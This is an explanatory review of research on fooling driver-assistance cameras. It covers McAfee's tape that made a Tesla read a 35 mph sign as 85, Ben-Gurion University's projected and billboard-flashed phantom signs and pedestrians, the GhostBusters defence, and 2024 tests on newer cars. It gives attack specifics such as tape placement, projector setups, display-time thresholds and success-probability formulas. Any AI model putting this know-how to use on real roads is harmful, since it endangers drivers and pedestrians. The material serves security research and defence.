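McAfee had some reason to expect that its stickers would work on a camera whose software it could not examine. One attack had already fooled other networks in the laboratory. The company also cited a 2016 study by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, in which inputs made to fool one type of model fooled a quite different type 82% of the time.

The test cars were a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with HW1 and the EyeQ3. According to McAfee, the stickers worked on them almost immediately and repeatedly. On the Model X, the stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85.

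In the laboratory examples McAfee showed, the webcam classifier read the altered 35 as 45, not 85. The company did not make clear whether the same stickers produced both readings. If they did, the attack transferred only in that it still caused an error, and the specific wrong number came from how the EyeQ3 reads digits. McAfee called the result on the cars a targeted attack, but it did not say in its account that the team was aiming for 85 before the car displayed it.

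The researchers next removed stickers one at a time to find when the misreading would stop. They began with four, in the only positions that had confused the webcam, and the car kept displaying the wrong limit as they took them away. They ended with a single strip of tape across the middle of the 3, and the camera still read 85. On this sign, at least, the commercial camera was easier to fool than the laboratory classifier. This may be partly because the EyeQ3 has to find a small sign in a whole road scene before it can read it, but McAfee could not inspect the chip to check.

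### How often the camera read 85

Drawing on McAfee's published matrix of test results, The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* reported that the team tested a Model X 125 times over four days, using various arrangements of tape and stickers. The single strip was used in 43 tests, and the camera read 85 in 25 of those 43 (58%).

A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the misreading was "not quite 100 per cent reliable" when the car was moving, but it occurred in only 58% of 43 tests. With so few tests, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 43% to 72% if the results were independent. Repeated tests of one car over four days may not be fully independent, so the range is probably wider.

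The Register did not report the distances, lighting or speeds for these tests, or what the camera displayed in the 18 that did not produce 85. McAfee said in general terms that it had developed its laboratory attacks to withstand changes in angle, light and reflectivity, and that the results on the Mobileye camera were "relatively consistent". The 58% is a share of tests, so it is not comparable to Eykholt and colleagues' 84.8%, which is a share of video frames. In each test, the camera presumably had many frames in which to read the sign.

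### From the display to the accelerator

A wrong speed limit on the display does not by itself change a car's speed, so McAfee looked for a function that used the number. On a Tesla owners' forum, most owners thought that TACC could take its speed from road signs, though some were unsure. The release notes for version 6.1 of the Model S software supported the majority view. According to the notes, drivers could now adjust the set speed to the one determined by Speed Assist. Tesla had introduced Speed Assist in 2014, and in the test cars it used the speed limit that the camera had read.

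Shivangee Trivedi, who led the research, tested this with Mark Bereza, a colleague who owned a Tesla with both functions. McAfee's video begins with the car rolling slowly and a small "85" on the instrument cluster, according to Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*. The driver then double-taps the control lever to switch on TACC, and the car immediately accelerates towards 85 mph. The driver brakes at about 50 mph, so the car never reaches 85. McAfee's statement that the tape could make it "autonomously speed up to 85 mph" describes the target speed that TACC had set.

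Some reports claimed more than the demonstration showed. MIT Technology Review and CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* both wrote that the two cars had sped up by 50 mph, which is the difference between 35 and 85. Reports also differ on which car accelerated. The Register described a Model X, but McAfee's description of the video, which InsideEVs reprinted, names a Model S. SoS-VO's *How a Little Electrical Tape Can Trick a Tesla Into Speeding*, summarising a Vox report, specifies a Model S 70. McAfee is the better source on its own video, so the 58% and the filmed acceleration probably come from different cars. The mismatch matters little, since both cars had the same chip and McAfee got both to misread the sign.

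The double tap limits the attack considerably. McAfee got the car to speed up only when the driver double-tapped to engage TACC after the camera had misread the sign. Once the camera had misread it, TACC adopted the wrong speed every time. Povolny could not explain why the order mattered. He told Vox's Recode that the system was a proprietary black box (quoted in FenderBender, 2020).

Tesla's release notes describe a way for the driver to set the cruising speed to the current limit, so TACC may use the sign reading only when the driver does this. A car already cruising at 35 mph would then pass the taped sign and continue at 35, with the wrong number on its display. McAfee did not confirm this explanation, but it fits McAfee's finding that the car had to encounter the sign before the driver engaged TACC.

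Other vehicles would also have limited the acceleration. TACC slows for a car in front whatever speed the driver has set, and Stumpf concluded that the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic. McAfee was more cautious, telling The Register that collision avoidance and possibly the following distance could reduce the risk of a crash. These functions help only if the car detects the obstacle.

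The car had no effective check on whether 85 mph made sense. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* pointed out that even a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street would make nearly any driver suspect a mistake. A car could make a similar check using a map of known speed limits, and manufacturers were already adding such maps to their systems, according to Beene (2020) in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*. This would catch the misreading however the attacker had altered the sign, but it would be less help where the map is out of date, for example at roadworks with a temporary limit.

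### The 2020 car

McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, which did not misread the sign. McAfee did not name the make, but it cannot have been a Tesla, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras by then. McAfee called this testing "very limited", and its account does not give the number of attempts.

The number of attempts matters because the tape often failed on the old camera too. At a 58% success rate, three attempts in a row would all fail about 7% of the time, and four about 3%. A handful of failures on the new camera would therefore be fair evidence of an improvement, but one or two would be weak evidence. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions handled this kind of case, which is consistent with the result. The test used only the attack that had worked on the EyeQ3. Nobody had designed stickers for the newer camera, and a different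 alteration might have fooled it.

The result doesn't show how many older cars have the weakness. McAfee's figure of 40 million vehicles covers all Mobileye cameras, but The Register applied it to the EyeQ3 alone. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable and noted that nobody appeared to have run the test on EyeQ3 cars from other makers. Those cars might well misread the sign the same way, but whether they would then speed up depends on how each maker uses the reading.

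### Adversarial example or badly drawn 8?

Mobileye did not consider McAfee's altered sign an adversarial attack because it could confuse a human eye, a spokesperson said in a statement printed by CDRinfo. The spokesperson added that regulators determine the fonts on traffic signs, so driver-assistance systems concentrate on harder problems, and that Mobileye had designed this system to support human drivers. Intel also disputed the label, according to Mamiit in *Electrical tape on speed limit signs tricks Tesla vehicles into violations*.

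McAfee and Mobileye defined adversarial examples differently. McAfee's companion post defines one as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err, and the tape meets that definition. Mobileye added the usual condition that a person must still read the input correctly. Without that condition, repainting the 3 as an 8 would count as an adversarial example, and the software would be blamed for reading the sign as anyone would.

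Whether the tape meets Mobileye's condition depends on what people see, and there is little evidence on that. Jalopnik maintained that no sober, sighted person would take the sign for an 85. McAfee reported that many people who saw it did not realise anyone had altered it, but did not say what number they read. They could have taken it for a normal 35 or a normal 85. A reader studying a photograph also has far more time than a driver going past. The obvious test would be to show people the sign for a second or two and ask for the number, but neither company reported doing so.

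The shapes of the digits give Mobileye's argument some support. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the two gaps on its left side. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3, which runs between those gaps, where the two loops of an 8 meet. In a small or blurred image, the gaps are harder to see, so 85 is the mistake one would expect from software comparing shapes in a fairly ordinary way. A stop sign, by contrast, looks nothing like an "Added Lane" sign, and only a quirk of the classifier can explain that error.

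Unlike most adversarial examples, including the 2017 stop-sign stickers and the picture that started the wipers, the tape also did not come from an optimization algorithm. McAfee's last step was to remove stickers from a sign, with the car's display as the only feedback. This short search ended at a change that someone could have guessed by comparing a 3 with an 8. McAfee did not say whether the strip covered a spot where one of the four stickers had been. If it did not, the laboratory attacks may have contributed little to the final result except the idea of trying a speed-limit sign.

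McAfee has a better case with the four-sticker test, because the team had worked out those positions on its own classifier and the EyeQ3 misread the sign as well. The result is still ambiguous, because the stickers produced the same 85 as the tape, and the EyeQ3 may tend to read an 8 when there is extra black around the 3. Testing the car with same-size stickers in random positions, as the team had done with the webcam, would help show whether the positions mattered. The matrix covers 82 tests of other arrangements, but The Register gave results only for the strip.

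If, as Mobileye holds, the tape caused an ordinary misreading and not an attack, then the same error could happen with no attacker present. Jalopnik suggested that vandals, rust or normal wear could alter a sign just as the researchers did. Mobileye also did not rely only on human confusion when it rejected such findings. In Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, a writer describes a call about a projected road sign that, in the writer's view, no human driver would have accepted as real. Mobileye insisted that this was not a flaw either.

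Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that McAfee's findings showed why autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test" of how they respond to real situations on the road. Such a test could include worn and defaced signs, and a car that set its speed to 85 mph after passing the taped sign would fail under either company's definition.

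## How did projected and flashed images make the cars brake or warn?

Driver-assistance software finds people, vehicles and signs by matching visual features, and a picture of a stop sign has the same outline, colours and lettering as a real one. Ben Nassi's group at Ben-Gurion University tested whether pictures could fool the software by projecting them onto roads and buildings and showing them on a screen. A Mobileye 630 PRO displayed false speed limits. A Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian, followed projected lane lines and stopped for a stop sign that appeared briefly in an advertisement. Keen Security Lab and McAfee had both searched for marks that would make the software misread a scene. Nassi's group did not need to, because it used unmodified images and did not have to know how the software worked, as Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* points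 out.

### A 90 km/h sign in a 30 km/h street

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) began with the Mobileye unit, which can warn the driver but cannot brake or steer. In *MobilBye*, they projected a speed-limit sign onto a white screen from a tripod about 2.5 metres away while driving a Renault Captur in a straight line at about 25 km/h. The unit did not detect signs less than 16 centimetres across, but it recognized larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. The group also made 20 drives in every hour of the day. The projected sign worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night, and the researchers thought a better projector might raise the success rate.

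The researchers then changed the sign to find out what the 630 PRO checked. It rejected all seven wrong outlines they tried, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star, but accepted every colour scheme, even plain black and white. They concluded that the unit relied on shape alone. They could not inspect its software, but the camera may be part of the reason. Mobileye's camera in the 2016 Model S was monochrome, and if the 630 PRO has a similar one, its software has little or no colour to check.

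The group also projected 21 speed limits that drivers do not see on real roads, such as 43 and 190, and the unit ignored 15 of them. It displayed the 5 correctly and showed the other five as ordinary limits. It read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The paper's conclusion that the system does not ignore such signs therefore holds for only six of the 21. The software may compare the digits with a fixed list of limits and drop numbers that are not close to any of them, though this is a guess.

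The unit had no comparable check on whether a sign suited its location. For the final test, the group mounted the projector on a drone and drove the Captur down a narrow university street. The drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building, and the unit displayed 90 where the limit was 30. Nassi and colleagues describe only one such projection and do not give the car's speed, but the many drives past the screen make the result believable.

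### A projected pedestrian in front of a Tesla

The second target was a Tesla Model X with HW2.5. A person held the projector because local law restricted drone flights, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, Ben-Gurion University's security research centre. Some reports mistakenly say drones attacked this car as well. SciTechDaily's *Autonomous Vehicles Fooled by Phantom Images Projected From Drone* (2020), which reprints a press release from the university, describes a drone projecting lane markers. The projectors cost $200 to $300, and one that worked was rated at only 100 lumens, a small fraction of an office projector's output.

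In the test described in most detail, the group closed a road with the local authorities' permission, projected a human figure onto it and drove the Tesla towards the figure with the cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reposted Wired article, says that the Tesla stopped and that the pedestrian had appeared for only a fraction of a second. However, the researchers' own figures show that the car slowed by 4 mph, and they presented the test as an ordinary phantom attack, separate from those that used brief flashes.

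Projecting onto a road is harder than projecting onto a wall. Nassi told Threatpost, for *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, that the group had to distort the figure so that it looked straight to the car's camera, since the projector stood at the side of the road. The group also brightened the figure because a road surface reflects little light. The distorted figure can look right from only one direction of approach, and any other light on the road makes it harder to see. According to Wired, the projections fooled the Tesla at night, when they were visible.

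The group also projected an image of a car, which the same Tesla detected as a real one. The Tesla followed projected lane lines that curved towards the other side of the road, until the driver braked and took control. Keen Security Lab had achieved a similar result with stickers. The lane result needs less explanation because projected and painted lines are both flat, bright strips on asphalt.

### A stop sign in an advertisement

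The group's next tests simulated an attacker who hacks an internet-connected billboard and adds a road sign to its video. *Demo*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the test on a Tesla. To avoid hacking a real billboard, the researchers put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and powered it from another car. They took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and inserted a stop sign in the upper left corner for a few frames. The Tesla, this time a Model X with the newer HW3 computer, approached on Autopilot, detected the stop sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

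A widescreen television of that size is about 52 centimetres high, so the sign in its corner must have been smaller. The workshop paper does not give the car's speed, the distance at which it reacted or the number of runs.

It also doesn't describe a run with the unaltered advertisement. That control would have been useful because the television was a solid object in the road, and a car may brake for an obstacle whatever the screen shows. The car did identify a stop sign and then stopped, so the sign is by far the most likely cause. But this is a poor test of the researchers' larger claim, that the car gives its camera priority over its other sensors, because those sensors had a real object to detect.

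*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), the group's main paper, reports that a sign in a billboard advertisement also made the Mobileye 630 PRO give false notifications. To make the sign harder to notice, the researchers wrote an algorithm that picks the parts of each picture least likely to attract a viewer's eye. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Wired that the driver "won't even notice at all". The workshop paper makes the weaker claim that the image is hard to perceive.

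### Which tests needed an experimental function?

Tesla declined to comment on the first round of results because the researchers had used an experimental stop-sign function in its software and so had changed the car's configuration. That complaint applies to only one demonstration, in which, according to Threatpost, the researchers used the function to show that the HW2.5 car would also detect projected stop signs. They left this demonstration out of their paper because Tesla had not released the function to customers.

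The researchers said they had done nothing to influence the braking for the pedestrian or the steering along the false lane lines. This is credible because neither result involves a stop sign, and Autopilot detected pedestrians and lanes in any customer's car. The Mobileye tests used a unit that anyone could buy.

The billboard test depends on the car responding to stop signs, so it is less clear whether its result applies to ordinary Teslas. The researchers said the experimental code was no longer in Tesla's firmware by February 2020, and they published the HW3 result that October. This suggests that the HW3 car was using a newer function that Tesla intended for customers, but the researchers did not specify in the workshop paper which function was active. Until that is known, the billboard result is weaker evidence about ordinary Teslas than the pedestrian result, although it is more famous.

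### How long does an image have to last?

The researchers tested how the length of time a stop sign appeared affected detection by projecting signs onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the Model X. The projector showed 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 milliseconds. The researchers made 24 videos: the sign appeared for one frame in every second in the first, two consecutive frames in the second, and so on up to the whole second. Within each video, the sign appeared one frame later every second so that the result would not depend on a chance match in timing between the projector and the car's camera. The success rate for each video was the share of appearances that the car detected.

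Signs that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds (ten frames) succeeded every time. If the group played each video once, the ten-frame video showed the sign 15 times and the longer ones showed it 105 times in all. That is enough to trust the threshold for this arrangement, but it is weaker evidence for a small sign on a distant billboard, or for a pedestrian, for which the software may use a different rule.

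Wired and Kaspersky report that the Mobileye unit needed to see a projected sign for an eighth of a second, or 125 milliseconds. The 2019 paper gives 100 milliseconds and reports that shorter projections failed. The two figures are compatible if the group timed the Mobileye unit with the same kind of video as the Tesla, at 24 frames a second. Such a video can show a sign for 83 milliseconds or 125, but nothing in between, so a unit that needs 100 would appear to need 125.

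Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues thought the Mobileye limit was probably due to the camera's frame rate. A camera can miss a flash that falls between two exposures. Frame rate can hardly explain the Tesla's 0.42 seconds, though, because a camera slow enough to miss a 0.3-second flash would take only about three pictures a second, far too few for driving. Kaspersky gives the more convincing reason that such systems have a trigger threshold to reduce false positives, for example from dirt on the lens. A speck or a reflection may look like an object in one frame, and software that waits for several frames will ignore most of these errors.

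Waiting has a cost, however, because the car keeps moving. At 60 km/h it covers 16.7 metres a second, which works out as follows:

0.125 s × 16.7 m/s ≈ 2 m

0.42 s × 16.7 m/s ≈ 7 m

A maker could defeat the half-second flash by making the software wait a full second before reacting, but a car at 60 km/h would then travel almost 10 metres further before it responded to a real stop sign or child. At 120 km/h, that extra distance would double.

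A longer wait would also do nothing against an image that stays in view, such as the projected pedestrian, which did not have to flash. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a later paper on phantoms, puts the false sign in a printed advertisement, such as one on the side or back of a bus. The researchers drove a second car with a Mobileye 630 PRO, which detected the printed sign as real. They chose print because defences against hacked digital billboards were readily available. The display-time threshold therefore determines how easily an attacker can hide a phantom from people, but has little effect on whether the phantom works.

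### 125 or 500 milliseconds?

On the *Phantom of the ADAS* project website, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues say that the Tesla in their billboard test stopped in response to a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds, but the workshop paper gives the duration as 500 milliseconds. The workshop paper is the better source because it describes how the researchers prepared the advertisement, whereas the website gives the number in a one-sentence summary. The 500-millisecond figure is also above the threshold that the group measured for the Tesla, while 125 milliseconds is far below it.

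The shorter figure probably belongs to the Mobileye unit. The February 2020 press release already mentioned road signs that appeared for 125 milliseconds in billboard advertisements, but it did not identify the system that detected them. The group had not yet published any test on HW3 at that point. Whoever later wrote the website summary may have attributed the figure to the wrong system.

The workshop paper also has a smaller inconsistency. It says the stop sign appeared for nine consecutive frames, or 500 milliseconds, which is true only at 18 frames a second. Nine frames last 375 milliseconds at 24 frames a second, the rate of the projector in the timing test, and 300 milliseconds at 30. So the sign was probably visible for roughly a third to half a second. At 375 milliseconds, its duration would have been just below the one that always worked, so a single success would still not be surprising.

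### Why did the Tesla brake for something without depth?

The Mobileye 630 PRO relies on one camera, so it had no other sensor to check the image against. The Tesla also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but a projected pedestrian reflects neither radio waves nor sound. *Demo* argues that when the camera detected a phantom and the other sensors did not, the car treated it as real.

The researchers infer from the car's behavior that it follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it reacts to an object that only the camera detects. On the project website they say they "believe" this is "probably" the reason, and the university's press release also presents it as a belief. Wired reported Nassi as saying, without that qualification, that Tesla has taken this approach.

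A simpler explanation for at least some of the phantoms is that the sensors never disagreed. The short-range ultrasonic sensors would usually miss even a real pedestrian until the car was almost there, and a person reflects radar much more weakly than a car does. A missing signal from either sensor is therefore only slight evidence that nobody is there, and a well-designed system would brake on the camera's detection without any special policy. Keen Security Lab had already found that no second sensor was involved in detecting lane lines. The researchers' explanation fits the projected car best, because a real car ahead should produce a strong radar signal.

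In practice, both explanations lead to the same dilemma. If Tesla required a second sensor to confirm every obstacle, the car would ignore projected pedestrians, but it would also ignore real ones whenever the radar missed them. Nassi told Wired that such a system would probably have some accidents.

Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous-vehicle security at Cruise, a self-driving car company, thought lidar had already solved the problem. Because lidar measures distance, changing the picture on a billboard does not affect it. He told Wired that the attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars. Miller had an interest in saying so, since Cruise used lidar, and Nassi's group had not tested any car that did. His argument is strong for a pedestrian projected on the road, because lidar would measure a flat surface where the camera detected a person.

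Lidar is a weaker defense against fake road signs, because a real sign and a billboard are both flat panels. Lidar would confirm a solid surface where the camera found the stop sign, but the car would still have to work out that the surface was a large rectangle and not a small octagon. Lidar supplies the data for that comparison, but somebody has to write the software to make it.

The 2019 paper proposed two remedies that do not depend on depth. Road authorities could print a code on each sign containing its type, location and a digital signature, and cars would ignore signs without a valid code. Cars could also check each sign against a shared map, a kind of check that would have caught McAfee's taped sign. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker who falsified the car's satellite position could undermine both remedies. The signed codes would also require new signs everywhere, and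 neither remedy helps against a projected person or car.

### GhostBusters

*Phantom of the ADAS* proposes a defence that uses only the camera, which its creators call GhostBusters. It starts work after an ordinary detector has found a road sign. The software crops the sign and its surroundings out of the frame and passes them to four small neural networks:

- The light network receives the brightness of the sign, because a projected or displayed sign usually gives off more light than a real one.
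- The context network receives the area around the sign with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is a likely place and the middle of the road is not.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has shifted since an earlier frame. As the car moves, a real sign shifts differently from the scenery behind it, while a projection shifts together with the wall it is on.

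A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It uses the internal activations of the other four, not just their classifications, so it can take account of what each one detected. The researchers preferred this committee to a single large network because a single network might learn to depend on one clue, such as brightness, and an attacker would then need to fake only that clue. They reported that at least one of the four disagreed with the others on 90% of samples, and took this as a sign that each contributes something different.

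The researchers collected the training data with a dashboard camera, first driving around city streets at night to record real signs and then driving past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the networks on 20,432 images from these drives and kept 5,108 for testing. For the context network, they used a separate training set of about 20,000 images, partly to include stretches of road without signs.

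In the test, GhostBusters' committee of networks caught 99.4% of the phantoms with a false-positive rate of zero, meaning it rejected no real signs. A single network trained on the same task caught 97.6% at the same false-positive rate. Phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, and adding GhostBusters reduced the average to below 1%. These were research models, not the software in a Tesla or a Mobileye unit.

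GhostBusters is probably fast enough to run in a car, although Kaspersky expected that running several networks at once would turn cars into small clusters of supercomputers. It has about a million parameters and took 1.2 milliseconds to judge a sign on a powerful desktop graphics card. A car's computer might take longer, but a car rarely has many signs to judge at once.

### Would the figures hold on real roads?

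The false-positive rate of zero is the least reliable figure. The researchers tuned the decision threshold until there were no false positives, because a car detects so many objects that even rare errors would add up. That was the right goal, but a threshold tuned on a set of images guarantees a good result only on those images. The test set was also too small to show that errors are as rare as a car would need. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, a system that wrongly rejects one real sign in 1,700 would have had about a 5% chance of passing without an error. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day would reject a real one about every 17 days, and a million such cars would reject nearly 60,000 a day. The true rate may be much lower, but this test cannot show that.

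A car sees the same sign in many frames, so it could check several before rejecting the sign, which would remove some errors. But the test contained fewer independent real signs than its size suggests, because many of the images must have shown phantoms and neighbouring frames of the same sign are nearly identical.

The data also covered a narrow range of conditions. The group recorded its real signs at night, and a network trained on signs lit by headlights may classify them differently in sunlight. The light network could have particular trouble with electronic speed-limit signs, which glow as a billboard does. The phantoms in the data were projections, so the figures do not measure how well the system would recognize a phantom sign on a television like the one that stopped the Tesla. The data also included no phantom pedestrians or cars.

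The group tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Under eight white-box attacks, the committee was more accurate than any single network, by more than 50% on average. The researchers also argued that an attacker controls the pixels in the projection but not the wall, the sunlight or the car's headlights, and that a smooth surface that passes the surface network's check is often in a place that fails the context network's.

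This argument holds well for projections but less well for billboards, because a screen is smooth, stands beside the road where signs also stand, and does not need darkness. The reasoning also mostly concerns an attacker who fools one network while the other three still work. An attack optimised against all four networks and the combiner together is a harder case, and the reported gain does not show how the committee would do against one.

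How much a false rejection matters depends on which objects a carmaker applies the check to. The researchers suggested that a car could check only objects its detector considers urgent, such as a person it is about to hit. That would save computing time, but a mistake about these objects does the most harm, since wrongly rejecting a real pedestrian means the car does not brake, which is worse than braking for a phantom.

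## Do such attacks work on newer cars?

Some attacks work on newer cars, but most attacks designed on one system fail on other cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four cars of the 2023 and 2024 model years, and only 2 of 30 combinations worked. Attempts to make recent cars report a sign that is not there have been much more successful, probably in part because many cars keep signs in memory after detecting them.

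### Three attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues counted six earlier published attacks that used stickers or posters to hide or fake a sign in the physical world. Researchers had tested only two of these attacks on a production car, each on a single model.

The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which disable sign recognition most directly. It chose the three that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One was a later version of the stop-sign stickers from Eykholt's group, adapted to fool detectors, which have to find a sign in the scene as well as label it. The other two came from Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the three groups had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On research models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones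 or better.

The team designed each attack on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They then tried the twelve altered signs on the cars as transfer attacks.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect even a normal sign, and drove past it at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The team repeated every test three times.

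The four cars come from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra and a Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and a Hyundai Tucson from 2024. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car, so they label the cars C1 to C4. The results are therefore not evidence for or against Tesla. They are not evidence about Mobileye's current chips either, because the team did not say who supplied the cameras. The nearest evidence on those chips is McAfee's brief trial of a 2020 car, which did not misread the taped sign.

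C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations with six altered versions of each sign.

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid a sign. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. They were the stickers from Eykholt's group, when the team designed them on Faster R-CNN, and Zhao's attack, when the team designed it on YOLOv5. Each attack failed when the team designed it on the other detector. Jia's attack had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success on an unnamed production car, but it fooled none of these four.

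The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers, but the two rates measure different things. The published rates are averages over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. An attack that hides a sign in half the frames would therefore have a 50% success rate in the original papers, but might never count as a success in Wang and colleagues' test.

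Each combination also had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But the 28 failed combinations had no successes in 84 drives, so only a few of them can have worked that often.

The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes sales of all five brands, one of which the team did not test, and assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system. Without the untested brand, the share falls to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was.

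### Cars that remember signs

In the tests, the cars did not simply display what the camera detected at that moment. C2, C3 and C4 showed a new speed limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, where the limit starts. C2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed it.

To test how long the cars kept a sign in memory, the team parked each one, showed it a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. They then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. For example, the speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed that spot. C1 never behaved this way.

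Ordinary object tracking, which follows a detected object from frame to frame, usually drops an object within about three seconds of the last detection. These three cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and dropped it only once they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization. It is useful because a stop sign still applies when a parked van briefly blocks the view of it.

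The design helps a car against hiding attacks and harms it against fake signs. Suppose that a car gets ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that one detection is enough for it to remember. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed all ten times. If the stickers work 90% of the time at each chance, the attack as a whole succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If the fake fools the car just 10% of the time at each chance, the attack as a whole succeeds with probability

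1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The fake that usually fails therefore beats the stickers that usually work, by 65% to 35%.

The calculation simplifies by treating the ten sightings as independent. They follow each other within a fraction of a second, in the same light and from nearly the same angle, so stickers that fool the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 18 metres too. If all ten sightings always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the fake 10%. The true figures would be somewhere between these and the ones above.

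Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a general formula. The number of chances m depends on the distance d at which the car can detect the sign, its speed v, and the time t it needs to memorise a sign:

m = d / (v·t)

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Each f is the attack's success rate over one stretch of the approach. At 30 mph a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so if it needs 0.22 seconds to memorise a sign, it has ten chances to do so. The true memorisation time, t, is unknown. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second, or 45 to 2 chances at 30 mph.

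The formula gives much lower success rates for the three hiding attacks. Against a detector the attackers knew fully, the stickers from Eykholt's group hid a stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Their average success rate by frames was 56.8%, but the formula gives 6.6% because the car is almost certain to detect the sign at close range. On six other detectors that the attacks were not designed for, the three attacks averaged 39.1% by frames and 12.6% by the formula. The formula's figure is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars.

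The correction has the opposite effect for fake signs. Zhao's group had published both a hiding attack and a fake stop sign. Against a detector that the attacker knows fully, the hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as the fake sign, but the formula gives the fake sign 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. The gap is wider on the six unfamiliar detectors, at 64.2% against 12.4%.

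The formula probably understates the danger of hiding attacks, because it counts an attack as failed if the system detects the sign from 5 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 7 m/s². A system that detects the stop sign only in the last 10 metres may display it correctly, but too late for the driver or the car to stop at the line.

Wang and colleagues did not test alterations that make a car read one sign as another, as McAfee's tape did. They noted that the effect of such attacks depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attacker has to fool it from far away. If each new reading replaces the last, only the one taken closest to the sign matters for a speed limit.

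### Memory does not explain every failure

The team suggested that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on real cars. Its stop-sign results fit that explanation poorly. C1, the only car that did not memorize signs, still resisted all six altered stop signs. The only car that any attack fooled was C2, which did memorize them.

The three successes in three drives on C2 are therefore unlikely to be luck. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and C2 could memorise a sign it had seen for one second, so the stickers had to keep working the whole time the sign was within range on every drive. C2's stop-sign detector probably has a weakness that these two patterns exploit. Wang and colleagues speculated that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or may still be using an older model design, but they could not examine the software.

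The other attacks may have failed because the cars' networks differ from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so a pattern tuned on one network has little effect on another. The low test speed may also have contributed. By the team's formula, a slower car gets more chances to detect a sign. At 30 mph the cars would have had about a sixth as many chances as at 5 mph, and some of the failed attacks might have succeeded.

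### Fake signs from image generators

Two studies have tested fake signs, the more promising approach, on production cars. Both made the signs with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture matching a written description.

*Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, 2024) used a diffusion model to produce pictures that detectors take for stop signs, although the pictures lack features that people rely on. It reports that some of them reached an 88% detection rate while being stealthy to 93% of the people in a user study. When the pictures were printed, a Tesla Model 3's own software detected 73% of them as stop signs. That figure is a share of pictures and does not give the chance that any one of them would fool a passing car.

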